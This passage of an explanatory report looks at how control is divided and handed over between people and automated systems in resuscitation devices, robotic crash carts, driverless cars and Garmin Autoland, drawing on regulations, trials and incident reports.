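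| Defibrillator | Who judges the rhythm | Who triggers the shock | How a person can prevent a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Human | Human | By not pressing the button |
| Semi-automatic | Machine | Human, if the machine allows it | By not pressing the button |
| Fully automatic | Machine | Machine, after a warning | By switching it off or disconnecting the pads in time |
| Implanted | Machine | Machine, without asking | By holding a magnet over it |

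A semi-automatic defibrillator delivers a shock only if human and machine agree. The machine analyses the heart rhythm, which most passers-by could not do, and the person checks whether anyone is touching the patient, which the machine cannot do. This unusually neat division works because the two questions are separate. In the lane-change example, the driver and the car were judging the same gap in the traffic, so one had to be wrong whenever they disagreed.

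The algorithm is much better at avoiding wrong shocks than at finding every rhythm that needs one. In the study of children's rhythms mentioned earlier, the error rates were about 11% for missed shocks and 0.2% for wrong ones. This balance is sensible for a device that a stranger may use, and the patient gets another analysis about two minutes after a missed shock. But the second analysis may fail for the same reason as the first, so a team leader who can see the mistake has good reason to want a manual device.

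The analysis also takes time. If the ZOLL device pauses compressions for 6 to 12 seconds after every two minutes, the patient goes without them for 4.8% to 9.1% of the time (6 ÷ 126 to 12 ÷ 132). An expert who reads the rhythm in five seconds reduces this to 4% (5 ÷ 125). Some newer defibrillators remove the disturbance that compressions cause in the signal, so the team can see the underlying rhythm without stopping. If the screen shows a flat line, Soar and colleagues see no need to pause for a check.

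### Taking over from a defibrillator

Under the 2025 European guidelines, an advanced team that arrives to find an automated defibrillator already in use should follow the machine's shock prompts. The team should then switch to a manual defibrillator when possible, during one of the two-minute periods of compressions.

This is a planned and well-timed takeover by a human from a machine. The arriving team may well read a rhythm better than the algorithm, but taking over immediately could interrupt an analysis or delay a shock. During compressions, nobody needs to make a decision about the rhythm for up to two minutes, so the team can connect its own equipment without leaving a gap in control. Drivers rarely get such an interval, because a car on the road needs constant steering.

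An implanted defibrillator acts far more independently. It shocks the patient from inside without anyone's approval, and a rescuer giving compressions at that moment may feel the shock in their arms. If the device misreads the rhythm and shocks when it should not, holding a magnet over it temporarily stops the shocks but not the pacing, the small electrical pulses that keep some patients' hearts beating. The rescuer can therefore disable one function and keep the other, which is not possible with an emergency stop that disables a whole surgical robot.

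The guidelines also advise against leaving some decisions to machines or formulas. Researchers have tried to use the shape of the heart's electrical signal to choose the best moment for a shock, but Soar and colleagues see no role for this at present. One rule for stopping treatment predicts that a patient will not survive if nobody saw the arrest, the first rhythm was not shockable and resuscitation has lasted more than ten minutes. It made no false predictions of death in the patients researchers used to develop it, but in later tests its error rate exceeded the 1% that the guidelines consider acceptable. A wrong prediction would end the treatment of someone who could have lived, and the guidelines advise against relying on the rule alone.

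### Machines that press on the chest

Mechanical compression devices take over the hardest physical work of a resuscitation. A piston or a tightening band compresses the chest at a steady rate without tiring. The team, not the machine, assesses the patient and decides when to attach the device, when to stop it, and what else to do.

Large randomised trials of cardiac arrests outside hospital, including LINC and PARAMEDIC, did not find that mechanical chest compression saves more lives than manual compression, even though machines don't tire as people do. The European guidelines advise teams to consider mechanical compression only if good manual compression is impractical or would endanger the staff, for example in a moving ambulance.

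The trials do not show why better mechanics failed to help. One plausible reason is that attaching the device interrupts compressions at the start, when interruptions are most harmful to the patient, so the guidelines recommend that only trained teams familiar with the device use it. Another is that survival depends heavily on things the machine does not affect, such as how soon somebody recognised the arrest. Whatever the reason, the team still has to make the decisions when the machine takes over the physical work.

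The chest-compression device does remove one conflict between tasks. A team can safely deliver a shock from a manual defibrillator while the device is running, but has to pause compressions when a person is doing them, because the shock could injure that person even through gloves.

### The robot that nurses wanted

In the 2019 study, Taylor and colleagues spent three months designing robots together with nurses from five US hospitals. The nurses imagined a robotic version of the crash cart, the trolley that holds emergency drugs and equipment. It would drive itself to the bedside, open the right drawers and guide the team through the resuscitation. They also wanted a robot that could work out where everyone should stand.

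The nurses' boldest idea was for a robot to help them "stop the line", meaning to halt an unsafe procedure. It would point out that a physician had skipped a safety check or touched something that had to stay sterile. The nurses saw the robot as a neutral third party that could take on the burden of confronting the physician. In terms of the challenge rule, the robot would make the first challenge, so the nurse would no longer be alone in making the second.

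The idea is appealing because nobody can punish a robot for speaking up. But the robot may not be neutral, since somebody has to choose which mistakes it reports, and a hospital that discourages nurses from challenging physicians may not buy one that challenges them. A physician can also dismiss the robot as faulty, or the team can trust it too readily. Still, a machine can change a hierarchy without formal authority. Taylor and colleagues cite research that found surgical robots shift some power from the surgeon, who sits apart at a console, to the rest of the team.

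### What happened when researchers built the carts

In *Rapidly Built Medical Crash Cart!*, Taylor, Tanjim and colleagues (2025) built three prototypes of a robotic crash cart and tested the second at a two-day training event for emergency staff. This prototype had six motorized drawers and a driving base made from hoverboard parts. A researcher operated it remotely in a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a robot that seems to act by itself.

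Four teams worked with the robot and nine with an ordinary cart. Average perceived workload was 56.8 with the robot and 64.0 with the cart (p = 0.04). But the test compared individuals, and members of the same team share a scenario and a leader, so their answers are not independent. With only four robot teams, one easy session could account for much of the difference. Participants also rated the robot's usability at 39.4 out of 100, which counts as unacceptable on that scale.

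When one of the cart's drawers opened to suggest where an item was, most people overlooked it and kept searching. The cart's sudden movements startled people during critical tasks, and one participant yelled at it because it moved while they were trying to take something out.

People also tried to push the cart out of the way, but the motor resisted, and they had to squeeze past it in a cramped room. In the terms used for cars, the cart had hard protection, although this was unintended and had no protective benefit. People normally move a trolley by pushing it, so pushing the cart should have overridden the motor. Taylor and colleagues concluded that staff must be able to override the robot, for instance by stopping it.

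After showing the third prototype to four health workers, they also concluded that a crash-cart robot should help only when prompted. This conflicts with what the nurses wanted in 2019, because a robot that waits for a prompt cannot stop a procedure that everyone else is letting continue. The two groups may have had different interruptions in mind, since nurses welcome a robot that interrupts a physician on their behalf but not one that interrupts their own search for a drug.

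The third prototype communicated through speech, lights and alerts. *Help or Hindrance* (Tanjim, St. George and colleagues, 2025) tested it in a laboratory with 84 people, who treated a manikin in teams of three or four. Each team tried two versions of the robot and an ordinary cart. Workload was lowest when the robot spoke the location of supplies and used lights to remind the team about medication. This makes sense, because someone searching a cart can hear a spoken location wherever they are looking, and a flashing light can remind the whole team without adding to the noise. Fewer than half of the participants had a clinical background, and most of those had six months' experience or less.

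In a pilot study, the robot at first said "Kindly open drawer 1", and people rummaged through the drawers while they waited for it to finish, so the researchers cut the phrase to "Drawer 1".

Tanjim and colleagues' field experiment tested the robot in a more realistic setting, where teams of nine or ten treated a simulated one-year-old in cardiac arrest while actors played frantic relatives. Of the 115 participants, 45 returned the workload questionnaire. Those who heard spoken guidance reported less effort than those who saw lights (p = 0.021) or used an ordinary cart (p = 0.019). The test of all the workload measures together was not significant (p = 0.086), so the result for effort could be a chance finding among several comparisons. Frustration was somewhat higher with the robot, but not significantly. Participants had asked for items the cart did not contain, and the robot had no phrase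 to tell them so.

Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026), in *RFM-HRI*, then deliberately made the robot fail. In 214 interactions, each with one of 41 people, it had problems with speech, timing, comprehension or finding the item. People felt less in control after a failure than after a success. As the failures continued, they became less confused and more frustrated. They mostly wanted the robot to recover by speaking.

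A person operated the robot in all these experiments. In the field experiment, two physician assistants listened to the team, looked up each item and pressed a button. The carts had no authority of their own and made no clinical judgements, so the results concern how a robot should communicate. They don't show whether software could follow a noisy resuscitation, let alone recognise a physician's mistake. The robot was built to help teams find supplies sooner, but none of the experiments established that it did.

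### Saying who has control

Resuscitation practice suggests two rules for other emergencies. The designers and the team should assign each function to a person or a machine in advance, and anyone who hands over a function should say so aloud and wait for an acknowledgement. When pilots exchange the controls, for example, one says "You have control" and the other replies "I have control", so that they don't each think the other is flying.

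*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework from Xspark AI's SparkLab and several Chinese universities, applies a similar principle to robots and other AI-controlled machines. It calls for every transfer of authority to be explicit, with a record of who or what had control, when that changed, what information supported the change, and whether the recipient took over. Otherwise the human and the machine may each wait for the other to act, as can happen when a driver and a car share the steering.

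The framework also lists six things that a handover should communicate. The example below uses invented messages to apply them to a defibrillator that needs help from the team.

| What to communicate | Example | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Two shocks given so far | 5 |
| Detected hazard | Poor contact at left pad | 5 |
| Active task | Rhythm analysis interrupted | 3 |
| The system's limitations | Cannot deliver shocks | 3 |
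| Available actions | Press pad down or replace it | 6 |
| Remaining time | Next shock due in one minute | 6 |

At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, these 28 words take about 11 seconds. A resuscitation team can spare that time as long as someone keeps compressing the chest. But the teams in the pilot study would not wait for a robot to finish a four-word sentence, so they would probably not listen to all 28. A screen could show most of the list while the voice gave only the most urgent part.

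Preparation can shorten the message further. If everyone already knows that the machine cannot deliver a shock without good contact, and one person is responsible for the pads, "Check left pad" is enough. The main practical advantage of a protocol is that people learn before the emergency what they would otherwise have to explain during it.

### Practice, and the last second

However, the American Heart Association reports that resuscitation skills often decline within three months of a basic course. Short refresher sessions help, and in one trial the nurses who practised every month were the most likely to perform excellently after a year. Hospitals can organise this practice because they employ the people who will need it, but a car maker cannot call its customers in every month to rehearse taking over the steering.

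Untrained people may lose time by following instructions. In small simulation studies, checklists and similar aids generally helped professionals keep to the procedure. Three randomised trials found that such aids delayed members of the public by 30 to 70 seconds in calling for help and starting compressions. The American Heart Association therefore considers aids reasonable for professionals but recommends against them for the public. Most drivers are more like the public in these trials, since they rarely meet a real emergency and have never practised for one.

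Spoken transfers also need more time than many road emergencies allow. At 2.5 words per second, the pilots' six-word exchange takes about 2.4 seconds, but the car in the worked example had a time budget of 1.46 seconds. A driving takeover with a time budget of 15 seconds counts as low urgency, yet a driver who listened to the full 28-word message would have only 3.8 seconds left to act. Two challenges to a superior would also take several seconds if the challenger waited for an answer each time.

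Assigning functions in advance avoids this problem. The 2026 framework assigns fast physical hazards, such as collisions and loss of balance, to automatic protection because people react too slowly, and leaves people the decisions they have time to make. A protocol for driving could likewise give the last second of braking to the car, without an announcement or reply. Spoken exchanges would be useful afterwards, when the car has stopped in a live lane and the driver needs to know whether it is still holding the brakes.

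## The view that safety should never depend on a handover

A robotaxi has no driver to take over once it has stopped in a lane of moving traffic, and its only passenger may be asleep, drunk or unable to drive. Companies that build robotaxis therefore hold that a machine able to start a task must also be able to end it safely on its own.

They argue, in part, that a car that asks its driver to take over depends on someone who may have stopped watching the road (how well drivers take over is discussed in the next section). A car that can always bring itself to a safe stop doesn't need anyone to be watching. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on autonomous aircraft, told The Air Current that automating all of a function is generally safer than automating part of it, because there are then fewer chances for misunderstandings between person and machine. In 1992, for example, the crew of an Airbus A320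 probably gave the autopilot a command while it was in the wrong mode, and 87 people died.

However, a design that removes the person also loses whatever that person would have noticed. It is an improvement only if the machine detects problems and reaches a safe state more reliably than a person taking over would.

### How a driverless car brings itself to a stop

A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it can drive itself, including the area, the type of road and the weather. The car has to keep checking that it is still within these conditions, for instance by comparing its position with a map and testing whether its sensors and brakes respond normally. If a check fails, the car switches to a safe fallback, which regulators call a minimal risk condition. This is usually a stop out of the way of traffic.

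Pulling over is better than stopping in the lane, but it is harder for a car with a fault. Suppose the car from the worked example is travelling at 30 m/s when a sensor fails. Braking gently at 2 m/s², it takes 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop. To pull over in that distance, it needs working steering, a clear view to the side and a shoulder to stop on. If it can no longer detect what is in the next lane, moving across could be worse than stopping where it is. Braking hard in its own lane takes less than four seconds and a quarter of the distance, but leaves the car stationary in front of fast traffic.

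California, where much of the US industry operates, updated its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), manufacturers must now describe how the car reaches a minimal risk condition, and how it makes a controlled stop if it has no driver and can't reach that condition.

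Two accidents in the same document show how a fallback can go wrong. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a centre divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators found that it crashed within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. A diagnostic check meant to protect the car could wrongly treat a tiny rounding error as a sign that the car was in the wrong place, and this created an emergency on a road the car could have driven.

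The other accident happened in San Francisco in October 2023, after a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the safer choice, but here the car should have stayed where it was. To choose correctly, it had to detect what was underneath it as well as whether the kerb was free.

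### What remote staff may do

A driverless car that can't determine how to proceed can request help from a person in a remote centre. California's rules distinguish a remote assistant, who gives the car information or advice or sets it a new goal, from a remote driver, who performs some or all of the driving in real time. Both must be able to immobilise the car and bring it to a controlled stop. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) writes in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it aligned both definitions with an industry standard after companies complained that its draft did not match.

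Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, says it does not rely on remote drivers. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote staff respond when a car sends a request for help but do not monitor it continuously, and the car can reject their advice. About 70 remote staff were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only a US-based team, which handles crashes and other incidents, could move a stopped vehicle.

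Tesla allows more, letting its remote staff take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on answers from seven companies. That is useful for getting a stranded car out of a junction, but much too slow for avoiding a crash on a motorway.

The connection delay makes remote emergency driving unrealistic anyway. Waymo gives the median one-way delay as 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. With the longer delay, a picture takes a quarter of a second to reach the assistant and a command takes another quarter to come back, so a car at 30 m/s travels 15 metres, not counting the assistant's thinking time. In the worked example, an alert driver who needed 1.5 seconds to brake was already slightly too late, and the same person working remotely would need 2 seconds.

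So the car has to handle the emergency itself, and remote staff help in the minutes after it has stopped or slowed. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars will typically pull over if they can't reach remote staff in time. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Markey's office thinks frequent requests would undermine the claim that the cars are autonomous. The figures would show how often a car might be stranded if the connection failed, but even frequent requests wouldn't show that the cars are unsafe at the moment of danger.

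Advice can also do harm. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had all assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car that asks for help because it can't interpret a scene may also fail to detect a wrong answer.

### Waymo's record on city streets

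By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
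| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human rates come from police reports and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo's researchers weight them toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary from street to street. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32% of these are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The other two rows have no such correction.

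This is strong evidence that a car with no driver to fall back on can drive city streets more safely than the average person. But the comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so an alert, sober driver would be harder to beat. Waymo says nobody has good enough mileage data to compare its crash rate with that of alert, sober drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a US research institute funded by insurers, uses a smaller sample of about 50 million driverless miles and supports the same conclusion.

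The advantage is smallest for rear-end crashes, the kind that an unexpected stop could cause. Waymo's cars were in 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had about 169. That is 48% fewer, compared with 96% fewer at junctions. The method also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as two other cars colliding as they swerve around a stalled robotaxi. Police data leave out untouched human-driven cars too, so the comparison is fair, but it is a poor measure of the harm a stopped car does to others.

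### Why California closed its freeways to Waymo

The human rates also exclude freeways, so Waymo's figures don't show whether its cars are safe there. The company paused freeway trips in May 2026, and Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that it recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents involving closed construction zones. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told ABC7 that his car drove through a line of cones on Highway 101 and sped up, while a highway patrol car followed with someone shouting "Stop Waymo." Holt's (2026) *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that freeway trips resumed in late July.

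The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every city that had them. Its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

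Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that the one on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. But they expose a weakness in the case for doing without a driver. A car can fall back to a safe state only if it detects that something is wrong, and these cars drove on past cones and patrol cars that most drivers would have understood at once.

### When stopping is the danger

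A stop that protects the passenger may endanger somebody else, for example by blocking a fire engine outside a burning building. In January 2023 San Francisco's transport authority complained to the state that driverless cars were making unplanned stops of minutes to hours in traffic lanes. In August that year Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders, and one collided with a fire engine.

Many cars can also stop for the same reason at the same time. The Washington Times (2024) reported that seven Waymo cars on their way to a depot in 2024 met a road closure and stopped together, blocking other drivers until staff arrived. The only other route was a freeway they were not yet allowed to use without a human driver. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic signals across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, for a total of at least 53 hours. Emergency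 dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company clear the streets.

One remote worker for every 43 cars may be enough when cars need help one at a time, but it is far too few when a power cut leaves hundreds needing help at once. That is also when the city's emergency services are busiest. Waymo has since updated its software to handle traffic signals better during a blackout.

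California's new rules give police and firefighters several ways to deal with a driverless car:

1. They can phone a dedicated line, which the company must answer within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the car's situation.
2. They can speak to remote staff through the car itself, also within 30 seconds.
3. They can use a manual override, where the car has one, and drive it away. The company has to supply instructions for approaching the car, immobilising it and disconnecting its power.
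4. They can close an area electronically. The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, and no others may enter.

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the electronic closure and the response times. A 30-second answer is much faster than one that takes 53 minutes. But the two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, and a car that is stuck or boxed in can't carry out that instruction. A firefighter would then have to drive the car, find someone who can, or have it towed. Even a few minutes is a long delay for an ambulance crew with a patient in cardiac arrest.

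These measures would not have helped the officer on Interstate 280 much either, because the car was moving and the officer had only seconds to act. The officer could stop it only by putting another vehicle in its way, so that it would react as it would to any obstacle.

### Taking away the brake pedal

A firefighter can drive a car away only if it has manual controls. In June 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, proposed to stop requiring hand- or foot-operated brakes in cars that their makers never intend humans to drive. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, these cars would still have to stop within the same distances, and cars with manual controls would keep their pedals.

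The proposal follows from the view that safety should not depend on a handover. If the car never needs a driver, a pedal is an unnecessary expense, and a frightened passenger could stamp on it in fast traffic. Drivers in the shared-steering experiments did spoil some manoeuvres that the machine would have completed.

The firefighter's position is different because the car has already stopped and the firefighter could use the pedal to move it safely. California's definition of an immobilised vehicle covers this problem. A person at the scene can retrieve a car with manual controls, but a car without them needs a remote driver. Waymo says it doesn't rely on remote drivers, so a company working that way would have to add them, give responders another way to move the car, or send a tow truck.

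The proposal would also leave a gap in testing. A stopping-distance test checks that the brakes work when the software commands them, but not that the software will command them at the right moment. NHTSA is developing separate standards for that, but had not proposed any when the law firm Sidley published its briefing *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) in late June. The current rules, including the one about pedals, apply until a final rule takes effect, although manufacturers can apply for exemptions.

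### The aircraft that landed itself with two pilots watching

Emergency Autoland, a different kind of safe fallback, was first used in a real emergency over Colorado on the day of the San Francisco blackout. Garmin, an aircraft electronics maker, had designed the system with a 1999 accident in mind. In that accident, a Learjet lost cabin pressure, its pilots stopped answering the radio, and it flew on for nearly four hours before it crashed and killed all six people on board, including the golfer Payne Stewart.

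A passenger or pilot can start Autoland with one button. It can also start by itself, for example when an automatic descent after a loss of cabin pressure has continued for some time. The software keeps the aircraft clear of terrain while it picks an airport, taking account of runway dimensions, wind and rain. It then flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

Daleo's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air B200 took off from Aspen at about 1:43 p.m. on 20 December 2025. It carried two pilots and no passengers. The cabin suddenly lost pressure as the plane climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks at once. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* reports that the emergency descent system engaged automatically, followed by Autoland, which chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan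 Airport near Denver.

On the way there, the system broadcast the aircraft's position and announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. Both pilots were conscious and able to fly. They could have cancelled Autoland, but they left it on and watched it. The aircraft landed safely, and nobody needed treatment from the rescuers waiting beside the runway.

The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later explained the decision by saying that the aircraft was in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, and the crew did not know why the pressure had failed. The company also cited the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function", which meant the pilots could not choose the airport themselves while the system flew. The system also controlled the radio. Another pilot in the area recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone else replying that they would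 have to cancel Autoland to change it.

### Two readings of the pilots' decision

In *He Says, She Says*, flight instructors Casey and Casey, a married couple, disagree about it. Joe Casey has run thousands of training exercises on sudden pressure loss. In his experience, the pilots who cope best put on a mask and fly by hand, and the worst begin by pressing buttons, often the wrong ones. He thinks this crew did a good job but that the flight did not need saving, and he worries that other pilots will learn to rely on automation when they should be flying.

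Deanna Casey thinks the pilots made a right decision, but not the only one. They had little time, a noisy cockpit and information nobody else had, and they used a safety system that was already working. She would probably have taken over herself. She expects future training to encourage pilots to switch the system off, because they could then choose the runway and tell controllers what was really happening.

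Her view seems fairer, given the ice, the mountains and the unexplained fault. But the choice was less cautious than it looks, because Garmin built the system for an aircraft with no working pilot. Phil Straub, a Garmin executive, told The Air Current that a flight that has lost its crew is unlikely to end well. For that reason, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Autoland to lower reliability standards than airliners' automatic landing systems.

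Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland crashes on one emergency landing in 1,000. If the pilots are unconscious, so that the aircraft would otherwise certainly crash, Autoland saves 999 aircraft out of 1,000. If the pilots are fit and would crash only once in 10,000 such emergencies, letting Autoland land makes a crash ten times as likely. In ice and cloud, with an unknown fault, the pilots' risk of crashing would be higher, and the crew had to guess whether it was higher than Autoland's.

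They also may not have had all the information they needed for that guess. Autoland can't perform a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing, climbs away and tries again, and the flight manual supplement doesn't mention this limitation. If a vehicle had driven onto the runway at the last moment, the pilots would have had only seconds to notice it, cancel the system and climb away by hand. That would have been a handover at a very low altitude, even though the system was intended to make handovers unnecessary.

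It would be better to give a conscious crew more choices, such as letting the system keep flying while they choose an airport, use the radio normally and correct the announcement. Garmin says it will look for improvements. But one success can't show how reliable the system is. Joe Casey estimates that the 1,700 or so aircraft with Autoland had flown about 250,000 hours before anyone really needed it, and nobody has yet pressed the button in an emergency.

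### Where there is no safe state to reach

Fallbacks work best when a safe state is quick to reach and easy to recognise. A car on a quiet street can usually reach one in seconds by stopping. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so Autoland needs a suitable runway and perhaps twenty minutes of working engines and controls. Designers can sometimes create a safe state where there was none. Cirrus fits its light aircraft with a parachute that can lower the whole plane, and credits it with saving 270 lives since 2002.

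Even on the road, this approach mostly postpones the handover rather than eliminating it. Somebody still has to move the stranded car, but they have minutes to do it instead of a second and a half. That extra time is probably the best argument for the approach. It helps much less at a fire, where other people may be in danger during those minutes.

A surgical robot may have no safe state to reach, since stopping can leave the patient bleeding. The problem is worse in resuscitation, because when a chest-compression machine stops, the patient's blood stops circulating, and the only fallback is a person who starts compressions by hand within seconds.

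Applied strictly, the rule would forbid robots from taking part in most operations, since no current robot can finish one alone after a serious failure. A more sensible, weaker rule would let a robot start only if someone in the room can finish the operation by hand, but the patient's safety would then still depend on a handover.

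## Can a person take control back in time?

Most of the research on this question is about cars, because a driver may have only a few seconds to take over, while surgical teams usually have minutes to replace a failed robot.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies driving automation by level. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in without being prompted. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may look away but must take over when prompted by the car. People who trust a human backup think drivers can do this reliably enough, given sufficient notice.

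### How long drivers take

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found no single takeover time that fits all situations. The 2.72-second average quoted earlier comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 520 average times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. The mean was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in relaxed ones.

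Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments, which is a better way to isolate causes.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | +0.29 s |
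| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Getting a request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The rows for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration are each based on five or fewer studies. The effects also can't simply be added, because they come from different experiments.

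Age had no consistent effect. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, a phone conversation made little difference, but heavy traffic added about a second to young drivers' times (from 2.58 seconds to 3.52), presumably because they had more to take in.

### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

A driver can grab the wheel without knowing what is in the next lane. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers given seven seconds to take over did so after 2.89 seconds on average, but they still had little awareness of the situation. Drivers given five seconds took an average of 2.10. Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers with little time tend to take over quickly and then drive poorly, partly because they overreact.

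So a short takeover time isn't evidence of a safe handover. Marieke Martens and Bo Zhang, who worked on the 2019 analysis, note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that the analysis covered takeover time and not takeover quality. Drivers can respond to some situations with almost no understanding of them. In one experiment, participants braked 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. Choosing between braking and swerving with a lorry alongside takes longer.

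### What the averages hide

Most drivers take back control fairly quickly, but some take much longer. A car that allows only the average takeover time will therefore give many drivers too little time.

In one of the heavy-traffic experiments, older drivers needed an average of 3.41 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.39 seconds. A driver also needs time to act after taking over. Li and colleagues (2021) tested buffers of three to six seconds and found that four seconds was the minimum for an acceptable collision rate.

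| Time budget | Drivers who have not taken over when it ends | Drivers with less than 4 s left after taking over |
|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 2% | 55% |
| 10 s | 0.2% | 5% |

Researchers have often given distracted drivers seven seconds to take back control. On these assumptions, nearly all drivers would have begun to steer or brake by then, but more than half would have started too late for comfort. Ten seconds is much better, but one driver in 20 would still be short of time.

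Simulators probably make people look faster at taking over than they would be on an ordinary journey. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Participants know they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen, and many take over several times in an hour. A car owner's first emergency may come after months without one, and people take one second longer to take over the first time than the next. Zhang and colleagues also had to leave out two important factors, drowsiness and the length of the automated drive, because too few papers recorded them.

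Some evidence suggests that people can take over faster than this. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars. But the people in those cars were probably trained test drivers who expected to intervene, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly somebody reading emails would take over.

The experiments suggest budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtract typical takeover times from these budgets and get an average buffer of 6.0 seconds, more than twice the takeover time. This average is uncertain because in eight of the 11 studies they list, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so those studies could not show whether drivers would have done better with more time. The average also falls to 5.3 seconds without the one study that recommended 15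 seconds.

### The ten-second rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the main international rule for Level 3 cars. It covers systems that drive at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, and it sets out how a request to take over works.

1. The car issues the request as soon as it detects a problem it can't handle. If it knows about the problem in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop beforehand if nobody responds.
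2. The car keeps driving during the request, and may slow down. It also shuts off any film or game on its own screens.
3. After four seconds at most, it must make the warning more insistent.
4. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins to stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. A severe fault is an exception, and the car may then start stopping at once.
5. It brakes gently, normally at no more than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on. It changes lanes to reach a safer stopping place if it is able to, and otherwise stops in its lane.

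At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in the ten seconds before it brakes and another 163 metres while braking, so it takes about 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre to stop.

The regulation requires the car to wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over, but it doesn't guarantee that the driver will have ten seconds before anything goes wrong. If a car travelling at 130 km/h detects roadworks 200 metres ahead, it will reach them in 5.5 seconds unless it slows down. The regulation still requires the car to avoid the collision if it can, with full braking if necessary.

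The regulation also distinguishes holding the wheel from paying attention. During a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel ends the automation only if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Drivers can also take control by steering firmly, or by braking harder than the car while holding the wheel. Before any request, the car must check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it has detected fewer than two in the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver and must, within 15 seconds, ask them to take over. A car that used all of these allowances would begin to stop at least 55 seconds after its driver fell asleep. This delay is acceptable only because the car can drive itself in the meantime.

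Level 3 did not always include a compulsory stop. Inagaki (2015), in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Automated Driving*, warned that a Level 3 car could end up under nobody's control if its driver failed to respond. The stop fixes that and brings Level 3 closer to the view that safety should never depend on a handover.

### Carmakers are dropping Level 3 in Europe but not in China

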